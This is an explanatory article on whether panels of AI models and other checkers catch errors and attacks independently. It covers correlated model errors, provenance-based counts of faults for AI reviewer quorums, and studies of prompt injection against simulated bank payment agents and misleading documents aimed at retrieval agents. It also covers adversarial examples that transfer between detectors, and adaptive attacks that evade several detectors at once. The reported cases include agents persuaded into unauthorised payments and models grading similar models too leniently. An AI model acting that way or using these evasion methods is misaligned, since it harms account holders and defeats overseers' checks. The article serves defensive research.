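AI systems can now produce such reports in large numbers at almost no cost. Bara had an AI agent write reports on invented documents, then combined the reports using a method that treated each one as independent evidence. With one report, the method's range of plausible values contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range became far too narrow and contained the true value only 26% of the time. The problem went away when the same number of reports came from up to 16 separate documents.

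Reading a document again may correct a mistake in the first reading, but the agent tended to repeat its mistakes, with a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors in different readings. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 32 readings with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Bara also tested a program designed to remove duplicates by grouping similar reports. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while changing the number of genuine sources fourfold changed it by 0.04, which could easily have been chance. The number of groups therefore reflected writing style and gave users almost no information about where the reports' content came from.

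### Counting faults instead of reviewers

If a defender cannot tell from the text where reports came from, they need provenance, a record of where each piece of information originated and through whom it passed. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to use such records for groups of AI reviewers that must approve risky actions, such as deleting a database. The measure is the smallest number of upstream faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve the action. An upstream fault might be a false document, a broken tool or an out-of-date data feed. A reviewer's own mistake also counts as a fault, but it reaches only that reviewer.

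In one example, an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of the five rely on the same data feed. If that feed is out of date, it can mislead all three, so a single fault can be enough to get the wrong action approved. If only two reviewers relied on the feed, it would take two faults, and if the reviewers shared no information, it would take three.

Adding reviewers can't raise this measure if the action still needs only three approvals, because any three reviewers who could approve it before still can, and the same faults still reach them. New reviewers can even lower the measure. Suppose the feed reaches two of the five reviewers, so the measure is two. If a sixth reviewer joins and uses the same feed, the feed reaches three reviewers and the measure falls to one.

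The company can raise the number by requiring more approvals or by giving some reviewers a different source of information. In the original example, requiring four approvals out of five raises the number from one to two but causes more false alarms. Under a veto rule, adding a reviewer with separate information also raises the number, because every new reviewer must approve.

He and Yu prove that an attacker must cause at least as many faults as the measure indicates, provided the record includes every possible fault and everyone it can reach. If two reviewers use different online services, the measure for a unanimous decision appears to be two, but it drops to one if both services turn out to use the same database. Such discoveries can only lower the measure, so an incomplete record makes a group look safer than it is. He and Yu recommend treating sources as shared unless the record shows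 that they are separate. Even then, an attacker who can forge the record can make one source look like three separate ones.

The measure also doesn't reflect how hard each source is to corrupt. Three web pages that anyone could have published may count as three separate sources and a bank's own register as one, but most attackers would find it much easier to fake the three pages than the register.

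He and Yu tested the idea only in a simulation. The figures below show how often the group approved an unsafe action when one source of evidence was false.

| Three reviewers | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

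The reviewers also disagreed in 91% of cases when they had separate evidence, compared with 26% when they shared evidence. Such disagreement could alert an operator to a problem upstream.

Using different models seems pointless in the table because He and Yu built that result into the simulation. Each simulated reviewer who received false evidence had a fixed chance of believing it, regardless of how the other reviewers reasoned. A real model might notice that a data feed was out of date when another did not. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks to test this with real models, but have not yet reported any results. In one task, a monitoring service reports that nobody is using a database, while network and transaction records show that people are.

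Their comparison also left out faults in the models themselves. Three reviewers using the same model with separate evidence had a measure of two when two approvals were needed. The measure would have been one if the comparison had counted a flaw in that model as a possible fault, because the flaw would have affected all three reviewers at once.

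## How independent are AI models as checkers?

AI models often make the same mistakes, and several research groups have measured how often. Nearly all of them gave many models the same questions and compared the errors. The questions were not designed to deceive the models, so the results cover only mistakes made without deliberate manipulation.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli's panel of nine AI models was worth about two independent ones. The models came from seven families and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For instance, a model might have to decide whether "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies that he has an audience. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli counted their most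 common answer as correct.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Kohli also ran the panel on three other sets of questions. The last column below comes from a simulation in which the models kept their own error rates but voted independently.

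| Task | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because nobody can identify the best member without knowing the correct answers. The average model was right 67.5% of the time on the main set, so the vote gained 4.5 points over a model picked at random. More elaborate ways of combining the votes did little better. The most reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and a vote among independent models.

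In Kohli's data, when all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. Agreement was a useful sign, but a unanimous panel was still wrong about once in eleven cases, compared with about once in 5,000 if the models' errors had been independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* advises organisations to treat unanimous agreement between AI systems as a potential red flag, especially in ambiguous or novel situations, although disagreement was a much stronger warning in Kohli's data.

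People seemed to be more independent. By the same formula, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But Kohli simulated each group of ten by drawing answers at random from the hundred recorded for each question. This method misses any tendency for particular people to be wrong on the same questions, so ten real people may be less independent than the comparison suggests.

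Many of the questions were also ambiguous, so an "error" sometimes meant disagreeing with a narrow majority of people. This ambiguity explains only a little of the result, because the panel was still worth just 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. The figure may not apply to other work. All four tasks asked for a choice from a short list, and models' errors may overlap less when they review computer code or a long argument. Newer models have also replaced the ones Kohli used.

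### Adding more models, or different ones

Using more models did not raise the number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on samples from the same three collections of sentence questions and again found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

The same panel did better on two other measures. Li and colleagues found that the 32 models reproduced the split of human opinion as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers would. A third measure, based on how varied the models' errors were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. An operator who wants to know how people would divide on a question may therefore get more from the panel than one who wants a single correct answer. Neither would gain much from adding models similar to those already on the panel. Even an unlimited number of them would raise the 2.3 only to 2.4 and the 3.8 only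 to 4.0.

Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two members with models that were less accurate but made different mistakes. This improved the panels' accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Some of that gain may be luck, because they chose and scored the panels using the same questions.

Picking models from different companies is a poor substitute for comparing the models' errors. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

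In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which some models quote evidence for or against a claim, and an auditor model judges what each quotation establishes without knowing what the first models said it proved. Replacing an auditor from Alibaba's Qwen family with one from Google's Gemma family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or its errors more independent. When the models each judged 300 claims on their own, the Gemma model and the larger of two Qwen models were both wrong on 124 and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The two Qwen models were both wrong on only 88 and gave the same wrong verdict on 65.

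The second stage helped most when its errors overlapped least with those of the model it was correcting. In that case it raised the larger Qwen model's score by 10 points, to 186 correct verdicts out of 300. But the smaller Qwen model scored 186 by itself. All these models were small enough to run on one machine, and Pavlíček and colleagues originally developed their instructions for the smaller Qwen model, so its lead over the larger one may not hold elsewhere.

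### When two models are both wrong

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because they are both right, so their overall agreement doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another.

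On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picking. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also match more than a third of the time if one of the three wrong options was a common misconception.

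A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A customer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing from the second.

When one model checks another's work, it misses the errors they share. Kim and colleagues used a leading model's answers as the answer key for marking the other models. The leading model passed wrong answers that matched its own, so it gave weaker models higher scores than they deserved. It also marked stronger models' correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

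Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI models give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar the models were. One Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of a Meta model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). All nine markers gave higher marks to more similar models, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy.

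The highest correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting, but it is hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

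Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors will be correlated even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people toss separate coins to decide whether to forecast 40% or 60% for each event, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, because each error depends mostly on whether the event happened. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, and it may not be comparable with the human figures either. All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of shared error.

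### Why do models make the same mistakes?

The simplest explanation for the shared errors is that many models are built from the same parts. Companies often adapt a model that someone else has released, and the adapted versions inherit its weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that, on the larger leaderboard, pairs of models with the same underlying architecture agreed on their errors about 8 points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company about 7 points more often. But pairs with neither in common still agreed far more often than chance, so shared parts can explain only some of the overlap.

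Spiro suggests three other causes: overlapping training data from the public internet, similar methods of training models on human feedback, and similar designs. These are plausible, but Spiro did not test them. To measure the effect of shared data, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of text, which is very expensive for large models. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the most capable models made especially similar errors when they had been trained to follow instructions. They also concluded that using a different design might not be enough to make models' errors more varied.

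There is better evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets, including one in which 20 models rated job applicants. If this pattern continues, combining checkers will help least with the models that companies most want to use.

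Errors in the tests may explain part of this trend. If an answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to make the same mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of the total. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the hardest questions in its test had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)", even though experts had reviewed every question. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. This suggests that difficulty is not the main cause of the trend, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the answer key.

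### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions and did not let them search the internet. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% correctly. For all but five questions (98.4%), at least one model gave the right answer.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that the correct answer is among those the models give, but that no way of combining their votes recovers it. A vote fails when most of the models make the same mistake. If two models choose the correct article of the tax code and 13 choose the same wrong one, the wrong one wins. Someone who could look up both articles would need only one of the 15 models to choose the correct one.

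The 98.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A long list of candidate answers is useful only to someone who can tell which one is right.

The vote was better than the comparison with Gemini suggests. The average model was right about 75% of the time, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported the same advantage for panels of AI judges. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards answers from its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli argues that the two findings are compatible because Verga and colleagues compared panels with a typical judge, not with the best one available. The trios of programs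 in the Knight and Leveson experiment had the same advantage over a typical single program.

A user would have made better use of the 15 models with a stricter rule, accepting an answer only when all of them agreed. All 15 were right on 95 questions and wrong on only five, so at least 95% of the accepted answers would have been right. But the models would have agreed on only about a third of the questions, and the user would have needed another way to answer the rest.

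### Pooling searches for a flaw

Combining models can work much better when they search for something others can confirm. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that investigate other models for hidden faults. Researchers test such investigations by training a fault into a model and seeing whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can find it. Anthropic had also set such a test for four teams of people, who had to explain the cause of the model's odd behaviour.

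An agent identified the root cause in 10% to 13% of individual investigations, according to the Anthropic paper quoted in TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. When another agent combined the findings of several investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

A majority vote among the same investigations would probably have missed the flaw. If five investigators work independently and each has a 13% chance of finding it, at least one finds it 50% of the time, but a majority finds it only 2% of the time. When only one investigator finds the flaw, the other four can check the evidence instead of voting. For example, if an investigator reports that a model flatters its users whenever they mention their job, anyone can mention a job and see what happens.

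One reported flaw is therefore enough to block the model, but the report must come with proof, and other people can test it before acting on it. This removes most of the false alarms that make ordinary vetoes burdensome. The method depends on those tests being easy to run and conclusive. It would help much less in judging whether a moral argument is sound, because a reviewer who reports a flaw may have only another argument to support it.

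Shared weaknesses still limit what a pool can find. If four investigations were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. So if Anthropic combined many more than four, the investigations must have overlapped a good deal or lost some of what they found. Repeated runs of one model can find only flaws that it notices at least some of the time.

The combined investigations also failed 58% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no flaw. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, found seven out of ten planted behaviours. Planting flaws lets researchers measure success, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. Anthropic has since released a larger test set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, which lets researchers compare the tools these agents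 use.

### Programs that follow fixed rules

A *deterministic* checker is a program that applies fixed rules, without AI judgment, and always gives the same result for the same input. If the accounts clerk's software compares the account number in an email with the number in a register, the quality of the forger's writing doesn't affect the result.

Proof checkers are the strictest example. Mathematicians and programmers can write a proof in a formal language, and a program then verifies that each step follows from the previous ones. An AI model may produce a long, convincing proof with a subtle gap that a panel of similar models may all overlook, but a correctly built proof checker will reject the proof.

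A proof checker can't check whether the statement proved is the one that matters. A company might prove that its payment program sends money only to accounts on the approved list. If a forger adds his own account to the list, the proof is still valid and the program pays him.

Looking something up in a register has similar limits. In the Colombian study, only about half of the laws and rulings that the models cited in their written answers were correct. The others were wrong for the question or did not exist. A program that looked up each citation in a complete official database would catch the invented ones, but not a real law that has nothing to do with the question.

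The two kinds of checker can fail together, as they did in a fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues built. A program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the evidence, and an auditor model then judged what the quotation meant. To test whether the system would decline to decide, the researchers gave it evidence that belonged to other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the evidence included a note that an unrelated statement came from a prank website called React 365. The models quoted the note as proof that the vegan claim was false. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the auditor accepted it as proof, although a larger auditor from the same model family rejected it.

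Fixed rules also cause false alarms in cases their authors didn't foresee. Another claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy. Three pieces of evidence put the share at between 8% and 11%, and three models working alone all correctly classified the claim as false. But the system had a rule against comparing figures for a period that the claim didn't mention. The claim gave no dates, so in one version the rule excluded the evidence even though the auditor had accepted it. None of the six versions reached a verdict.

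Most of what people ask AI models to check can't be verified with a formal proof or looked up in a register. A program can confirm that a supplier's bank account exists and belongs to the supplier, but not that the supplier's explanation for a price increase is honest. It may still be possible to have a program check the parts of a message that it can, and leave the rest to people or models. But an AI model often picks out those parts, and if a manipulator can persuade it to look up the wrong company, the register will return accurate information about that company.

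## Does a manipulation that fools one checker fool the others?

Measurements of shared mistakes don't show what happens when a forger has worked out how to fool one AI model and then tries the same message on another. Researchers measure this separately. They build an input against checker A, give it unchanged to checker B and count how often it still works:

transfer from A to B = inputs that fool both A and B / inputs that fool A

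Suppose a forger writes 100 messages to fool checker A. Forty of them succeed, and ten of those also fool B, so the transfer rate from A to B is 25%. If either checker can block a message, ten of the 100 get through, compared with forty when A checks alone.

Transfer in the other direction can be very different. If B falls for only 12 of the 100 messages, and 10 of those also fool A, the transfer from B to A is 83%. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar imbalance when it tested whether persuasive text could divert AI models from their tasks on websites. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, the strongest model, also beat other models 82.5% of the time on average, but attacks that had beaten DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, did so only 39.1% of the time. A weaker model is therefore a poor second checker for a stronger one. On average, the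 other models in that test would have caught only 17.5% of the attacks that GPT-5 missed.

Many studies use "transfer" to mean the share of all the attacker's inputs that B gets wrong, including those that never fooled A. In the example, that would be 12% instead of 25%. The figure may also include inputs that B would have got wrong without any attack. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare without checking what each one counts.

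### Shared mistakes without transfer, and transfer without shared mistakes

Two checkers' ordinary mistakes can be highly correlated even when manipulations that fool one rarely fool the other. Two clerks who both misread faded invoices will make many of the same mistakes, but a forger who has noticed that the first clerk never checks payments on Fridays gains nothing against the second clerk, who does.

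Checkers that make different mistakes on ordinary inputs can still be fooled by the same manipulation. For example, two image classifiers may each be right on 99% of ordinary photographs and misclassify different ones, yet a pattern of tiny changes that no camera would produce may fool both.

Comparing how models process ordinary inputs is more informative than counting their mistakes. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared how similarly 20 openly available language models represented thousands of harmless requests internally, and tested which attacks on the models' safety rules worked on which models. Strong attacks transferred well between all the pairs that were very similar, but also between some pairs that were not. High similarity between two checkers is therefore a reason to worry that the same attack will fool both,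 but low similarity is only weak evidence that it won't.

### Why would different networks share a weakness?

Researchers first reported in 2013 that an image altered to fool one neural network could also fool another. One explanation is that the networks have similar *decision boundaries*. An image classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each label, and an attack alters an image so that it crosses a boundary into the wrong region. If two networks have nearly the same boundary, the same alteration often fools both.

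*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) describes two findings that support this explanation. Work from 2014 found that successful alterations fill large continuous regions rather than isolated points. A 2017 study estimated that the alterations that transfer can span about 25 dimensions, or 25 independent ways of changing the image. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely two networks' regions are to overlap.

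Researchers at MIT proposed another explanation in 2019. They argued that networks learn patterns that help predict the right label but can be reversed by a tiny change. For example, photographs of cats might tend to contain a faint texture that people don't notice. Networks trained on similar photographs could all learn to rely on it, and an attacker who changed the texture would then fool all of them.

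The two explanations are compatible, since learning the same fragile patterns could give networks similar boundaries. But the second suggests that a checker with different training data may help more than one with a different design. Neither explanation covers every case, because some adversarial examples, such as Nakkiran's, do not transfer.

Recent work on detectors of deepfakes (AI-altered or AI-generated images of people) suggests that training history affects whether an attack that fools one detector transfers to another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on the pair of detectors and was strongly associated with shared *pretraining*, the general first stage of training that many developers reuse. It also warns that low transfer may only mean that the attack came from an unsuitable source, not that the target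 is robust. A company that tests its checkers with attacks built on one other model could therefore be falsely reassured.

Cox and Bunzel argue that nobody can test attacks from every possible source, so they suggest using several source models, some very similar to the checker and some very different. The advice is sensible, but they have not yet reported how well such tests predict real attacks.

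### A payment test with little transfer

In a recent test of AI payment agents, most successful attacks worked on only one or two models. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, used 4,371 attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes. Contestants had tried to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making transfers that the bank's policy did not allow. Uchibeke replayed their messages to 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

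At the three middle levels of difficulty, the agent was allowed to pay only recipients on an approved list, so a payment to anyone else was a clear failure. Uchibeke replayed the contestant's whole series of messages for each of the 2,809 attacks at these levels, and the table shows how many models each attack defeated.

| Models defeated | Number of attacks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2,736 |
| One | 33 |
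| Two | 28 |
| Three | 8 |
| Four | 3 |
| Five | 1 |

When the models saw only the contestant's last message, just ten attacks succeeded, each against one model. When they saw the full series of messages, an attack that defeated one model also defeated an average of about 9% of the other 13.

That 9% probably understates how many weaknesses the models share. Uchibeke ran each attack only once on each model, and a model can respond differently to the same message on another try. Of the 130 successes in the table, 111 came from 103 attacks that all included false evidence that the bank had already verified the recipient. This trick worked on seven of the 14 models, about 15% of the time on average.

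Suppose each of those seven models had an independent 15% chance of falling for each attempt. About 41 of the attempts would then fool exactly one model, 22 would fool two and eight would fool three or more. The table's figures, which include a few attacks of other types, are 33, 28 and 12. So the models that resisted a particular message may often just have been lucky. But the other seven models never fell for the trick in about 700 tries, which luck is much less likely to explain.

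The results were very different at the hardest level, where the agent had no authority to pay anyone. At that level, 386 of 853 attacks got a payment out of at least one model, and 13 attacks defeated 13 of the 14 models. Uchibeke discounts these results because the bank's instructions told the agent to call the payment tool and promised that a guard would intercept the payment. The replays had no guard, so models that followed the instructions paid out. More than two-thirds of the payments went to the bank's own addresses. These results are weak evidence of the attackers' skill, but they show that one bad instruction given to every model can make nearly all of them fail together.

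### Misleading documents that transferred well

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, found much more transfer. They studied questions that a model could answer only by combining facts from several documents. Their misleading documents presented facts in a way that made the model confuse one thing with another, without using false statements or hidden instructions. In one example, the model was asked which drug reverses a particular blood thinner and named the antidote to a different one.

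Zhou and colleagues built the documents to mislead GPT-5.1, and succeeded on 83.3% of 144 questions. The same documents misled models from four other companies between 48.2% and 68.3% of the time, depending on the model and the software that ran it.

These percentages cover every question that the model had answered correctly with the original documents, including those where the misleading version had not fooled GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest figure, and the published counts imply that between 37% and 58% of the documents that fooled GPT-5.1 also fooled Gemini. "Misled" means the model went on to look up the wrong thing. GPT-5.1's final answer was wrong less often, on 63.2% of the questions.

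Two common cross-checks barely helped. A program that looked for unsupported claims left the manipulation's success rate against GPT-5.1 at 83.0%, because the claims were true. Asking the model the same question several times about the same evidence and taking a vote lowered the rate only to 75.7%. The most effective defence was a program that removed the misleading emphasis from documents before the model read them, which cut the rate to 15.3%. With that program, the model also got 5.6% of the questions wrong when nobody had tampered with the documents.

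### Can one hypothesis explain both results?

The payment and document studies might both make sense if transfer depends on what the manipulation exploits. A manipulation that exploits a quirk of only one model should transfer poorly, while one that corrupts evidence all the checkers rely on, or exploits a habit they share, should transfer well.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the clearest support for the claim about quirks. It used a program to tune two types of text to mislead Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. One type worked on that model 47.5% of the time and the other 61.3%. The rates were 36.0% and 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, and below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for one type.

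The rates on GPT-5 and Claude may also be low because these models are much stronger than Qwen3-4B and would resist this type of attack even if someone tuned the text to them. The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from this difference in strength and how much comes from the models having different quirks.

The results on documents fit the idea that models share habits. Zhou and colleagues point out that authors usually put important facts first and state them confidently, so treating prominent facts as relevant works well on honest documents. Models from different companies may all have learned to do this. The persuasion tests on web agents also fit this idea. Appeals to what other people do, or to staying consistent, worked on more of the models than other appeals did, and a model could learn to respond to both from ordinary human writing.

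Public contests also found shared weaknesses, but their evidence is less clear. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and attacks that worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones. But a later contest study, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), warns that contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others. This may have inflated the study's transfer figures, because an adapted attack doesn't show how well the original transfers.

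Corrupted evidence doesn't always transfer as well as the hypothesis predicts. The false evidence in the payment study worked on only half the models. The planted web pages in Chen and colleagues' tests often misled some models but never Claude Sonnet 4.6. False evidence can reach every checker at once, but some are better at rejecting it.

Results on deepfake detectors are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) altered images by amounts too small for people to see. Their attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time on the detector they were built against and 68.7% of the time on other detectors, even though such small changes seem likely to exploit one model's quirks.

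With images from a different collection, the rates were only 53.0% on the same detector and 55.8% on the others. These figures are hard to interpret because Serrano and colleagues counted every altered image that a detector got wrong, including any it would have got wrong without the alteration. The detectors were already noticeably worse on that collection, and random guessing between "real" and "fake" would be wrong half the time. Ordinary mistakes cannot explain much of the 68.7%, though, because the detectors judged unaltered images from the first collection well.

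The hypothesis could still hold if the detectors share a quirk. All five learned from the same collection of faces, so they may rely on the same faint traces of editing. This is plausible, but if we decide what counts as a quirk only after seeing what transfers, the hypothesis can't predict anything. To test it, someone would first have to measure how similar the checkers are, as Angell and colleagues did with language models.

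Changes too small to see don't always transfer between image models either. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested altered ballots on models that read votes and reports a transfer rate of just 0.6% between one pair. Invisibility is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer.

### When better checkers become more alike

Developers can strengthen an image classifier through *adversarial training*, in which they train it on altered images until it learns to resist them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested how this affects transfer. They built attacks on four small models, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tried them on eight larger models, also in both versions. The table shows how often the larger models still classified the altered images correctly, so a low figure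 means the attack transferred well.

| Attack built on | Tried on adversarially trained models | Tried on standard models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained models | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard models | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarial training gave good protection against attacks built on standard models. The adversarially trained models in the study were still right on 48.1% of images under those attacks, which is a fairly small drop because most of them were right on only about 57% to 69% of unaltered images. But attacks built on other adversarially trained models cut their accuracy to 13.2%.

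Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models learn to use. In their example, a standard model recognised an ostrich largely from the texture of its feathers and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. An attack on the second model has to disguise features that any good classifier would use, so it works on many others. This fits the hypothesis about shared habits well, but the explanation rests on inspecting a few examples, not on a direct test.

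The changes to the images were also eight times larger than those the models were trained to resist, so the results may overstate the problem for subtler attacks. Even so, strengthening every checker in the same way may make each one harder to fool but also make a manipulation that fools one more likely to fool the rest.

### Do ensembles "mostly not help"?

Wei Dai heard in 2018 that ensembles mostly don't help against adversarial examples, and that claim holds up fairly well for similar image classifiers. If we treat Serrano and colleagues' 68.7% as the transfer rate, a second detector with a veto would stop only about 31% of the attacks that fooled the first. A majority vote among three would do worse, because an attacker who has fooled one detector needs to fool only one of the other two. If each of those two is fooled 68.7% of the time, independently, about 90% of the attacks that fooled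 the first would get through.

The claim is too strong as a general statement about AI models. The text tuned to Qwen3-4B transferred less than 2% of the time, so a second checker from another company would stop at least 98% of what fooled the first. A second model with a veto would have stopped some of the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' documents, but many would still have succeeded. These estimates assume that the attacker targets only one checker. He, Wei and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one against an attacker who takes the whole combination into account.

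An ensemble's robustness also depends on how developers train it. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) found that ensembles of image classifiers were not very robust unless developers trained the whole group against attacks as if it were one model. With that training, they were more robust than a single model of the same total size. Serrano and colleagues got a similar benefit by training each detector on attacks built against several detectors, which cut the success rate of attacks built against other detectors from 68.7% to 6.2%. On the second collection of images, the rate was 55.8% before the training and 57.0% after, so the protection did not extend to unfamiliar images.

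Dai had asked about systems that differ in kind, and the payment study includes a good example. Uchibeke repeated the attacks with a program that checked each recipient against the approved list before letting a payment through. At the middle levels, the models alone paid someone who was not on the list in 140 of 76,842 replays. With the program, this happened in none of 69,297 replays, and payments to approved recipients went through in 25,370 of them. Persuading the model had no effect on the program, because the program did not read the conversation. The results call for some caution because Uchibeke founded the company that develops this kind of check, but he has released the data so that others can recount them.

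The program could not tell whether a payment to an approved recipient was justified. At the fourth level, 809 of 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. The bank's policy allowed such payments if they had the right documents, and Uchibeke did not try to judge which payments were legitimate. If a real attacker had wanted money to go to that recipient, neither a panel of all 14 models nor a check of the approved list would have stopped the payment.

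## What if the attacker can test against every checker?

Nobody in the payment study rewrote a message after seeing which of the 14 models had refused it. An attacker who can do that doesn't have to rely on an input that fools one checker also fooling the others. He can keep changing the input until every checker accepts it or the search costs more than he is willing to spend.

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence, or can test against it, and designs the manipulation to beat all of it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in a proper test the defender finishes the defence first, and the attacker then uses knowledge of it to attack. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker can try again.

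### One input against the whole panel

Warren He and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of three defences for image classifiers, each of which combined several methods. One defence used three separately developed detectors of altered images under a veto rule, so any one detector could reject an image.

The attack changed an ordinary image in small steps. Each step pushed the image towards a wrong label and weakened the response of whichever detector was flagging it most strongly. The final images fooled the classifier and passed all three detectors. They needed 60% more alteration than images that fooled an undefended classifier, but people still couldn't see the difference.

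An attacker who targeted all three detectors from the start found images that evaded them all, even though images built to evade one particular detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. A transfer test would therefore have made the three detectors together look safer than they were.

The other two defences combined parts chosen to cover each other's weaknesses. One used two filters, the first to remove small changes to many pixels and the second to remove large changes to a few. It had told altered handwritten digits from genuine ones with more than 99% accuracy when attackers didn't know about the filters. The other used 21 classifiers, most of them specialists in telling apart particular groups of digits. Both defences failed on every digit that He and colleagues tried. Getting past both filters took 23% more alteration than getting past the stronger one alone, and fooling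 the set of classifiers took 81% more than fooling a single classifier.

Combining defences therefore made the attacker's task harder, but not enough to matter. In their study, He and colleagues measured difficulty by the size of the alteration, which is a poor guide to how much time or money an attack takes.

### What later tests confirmed and qualified

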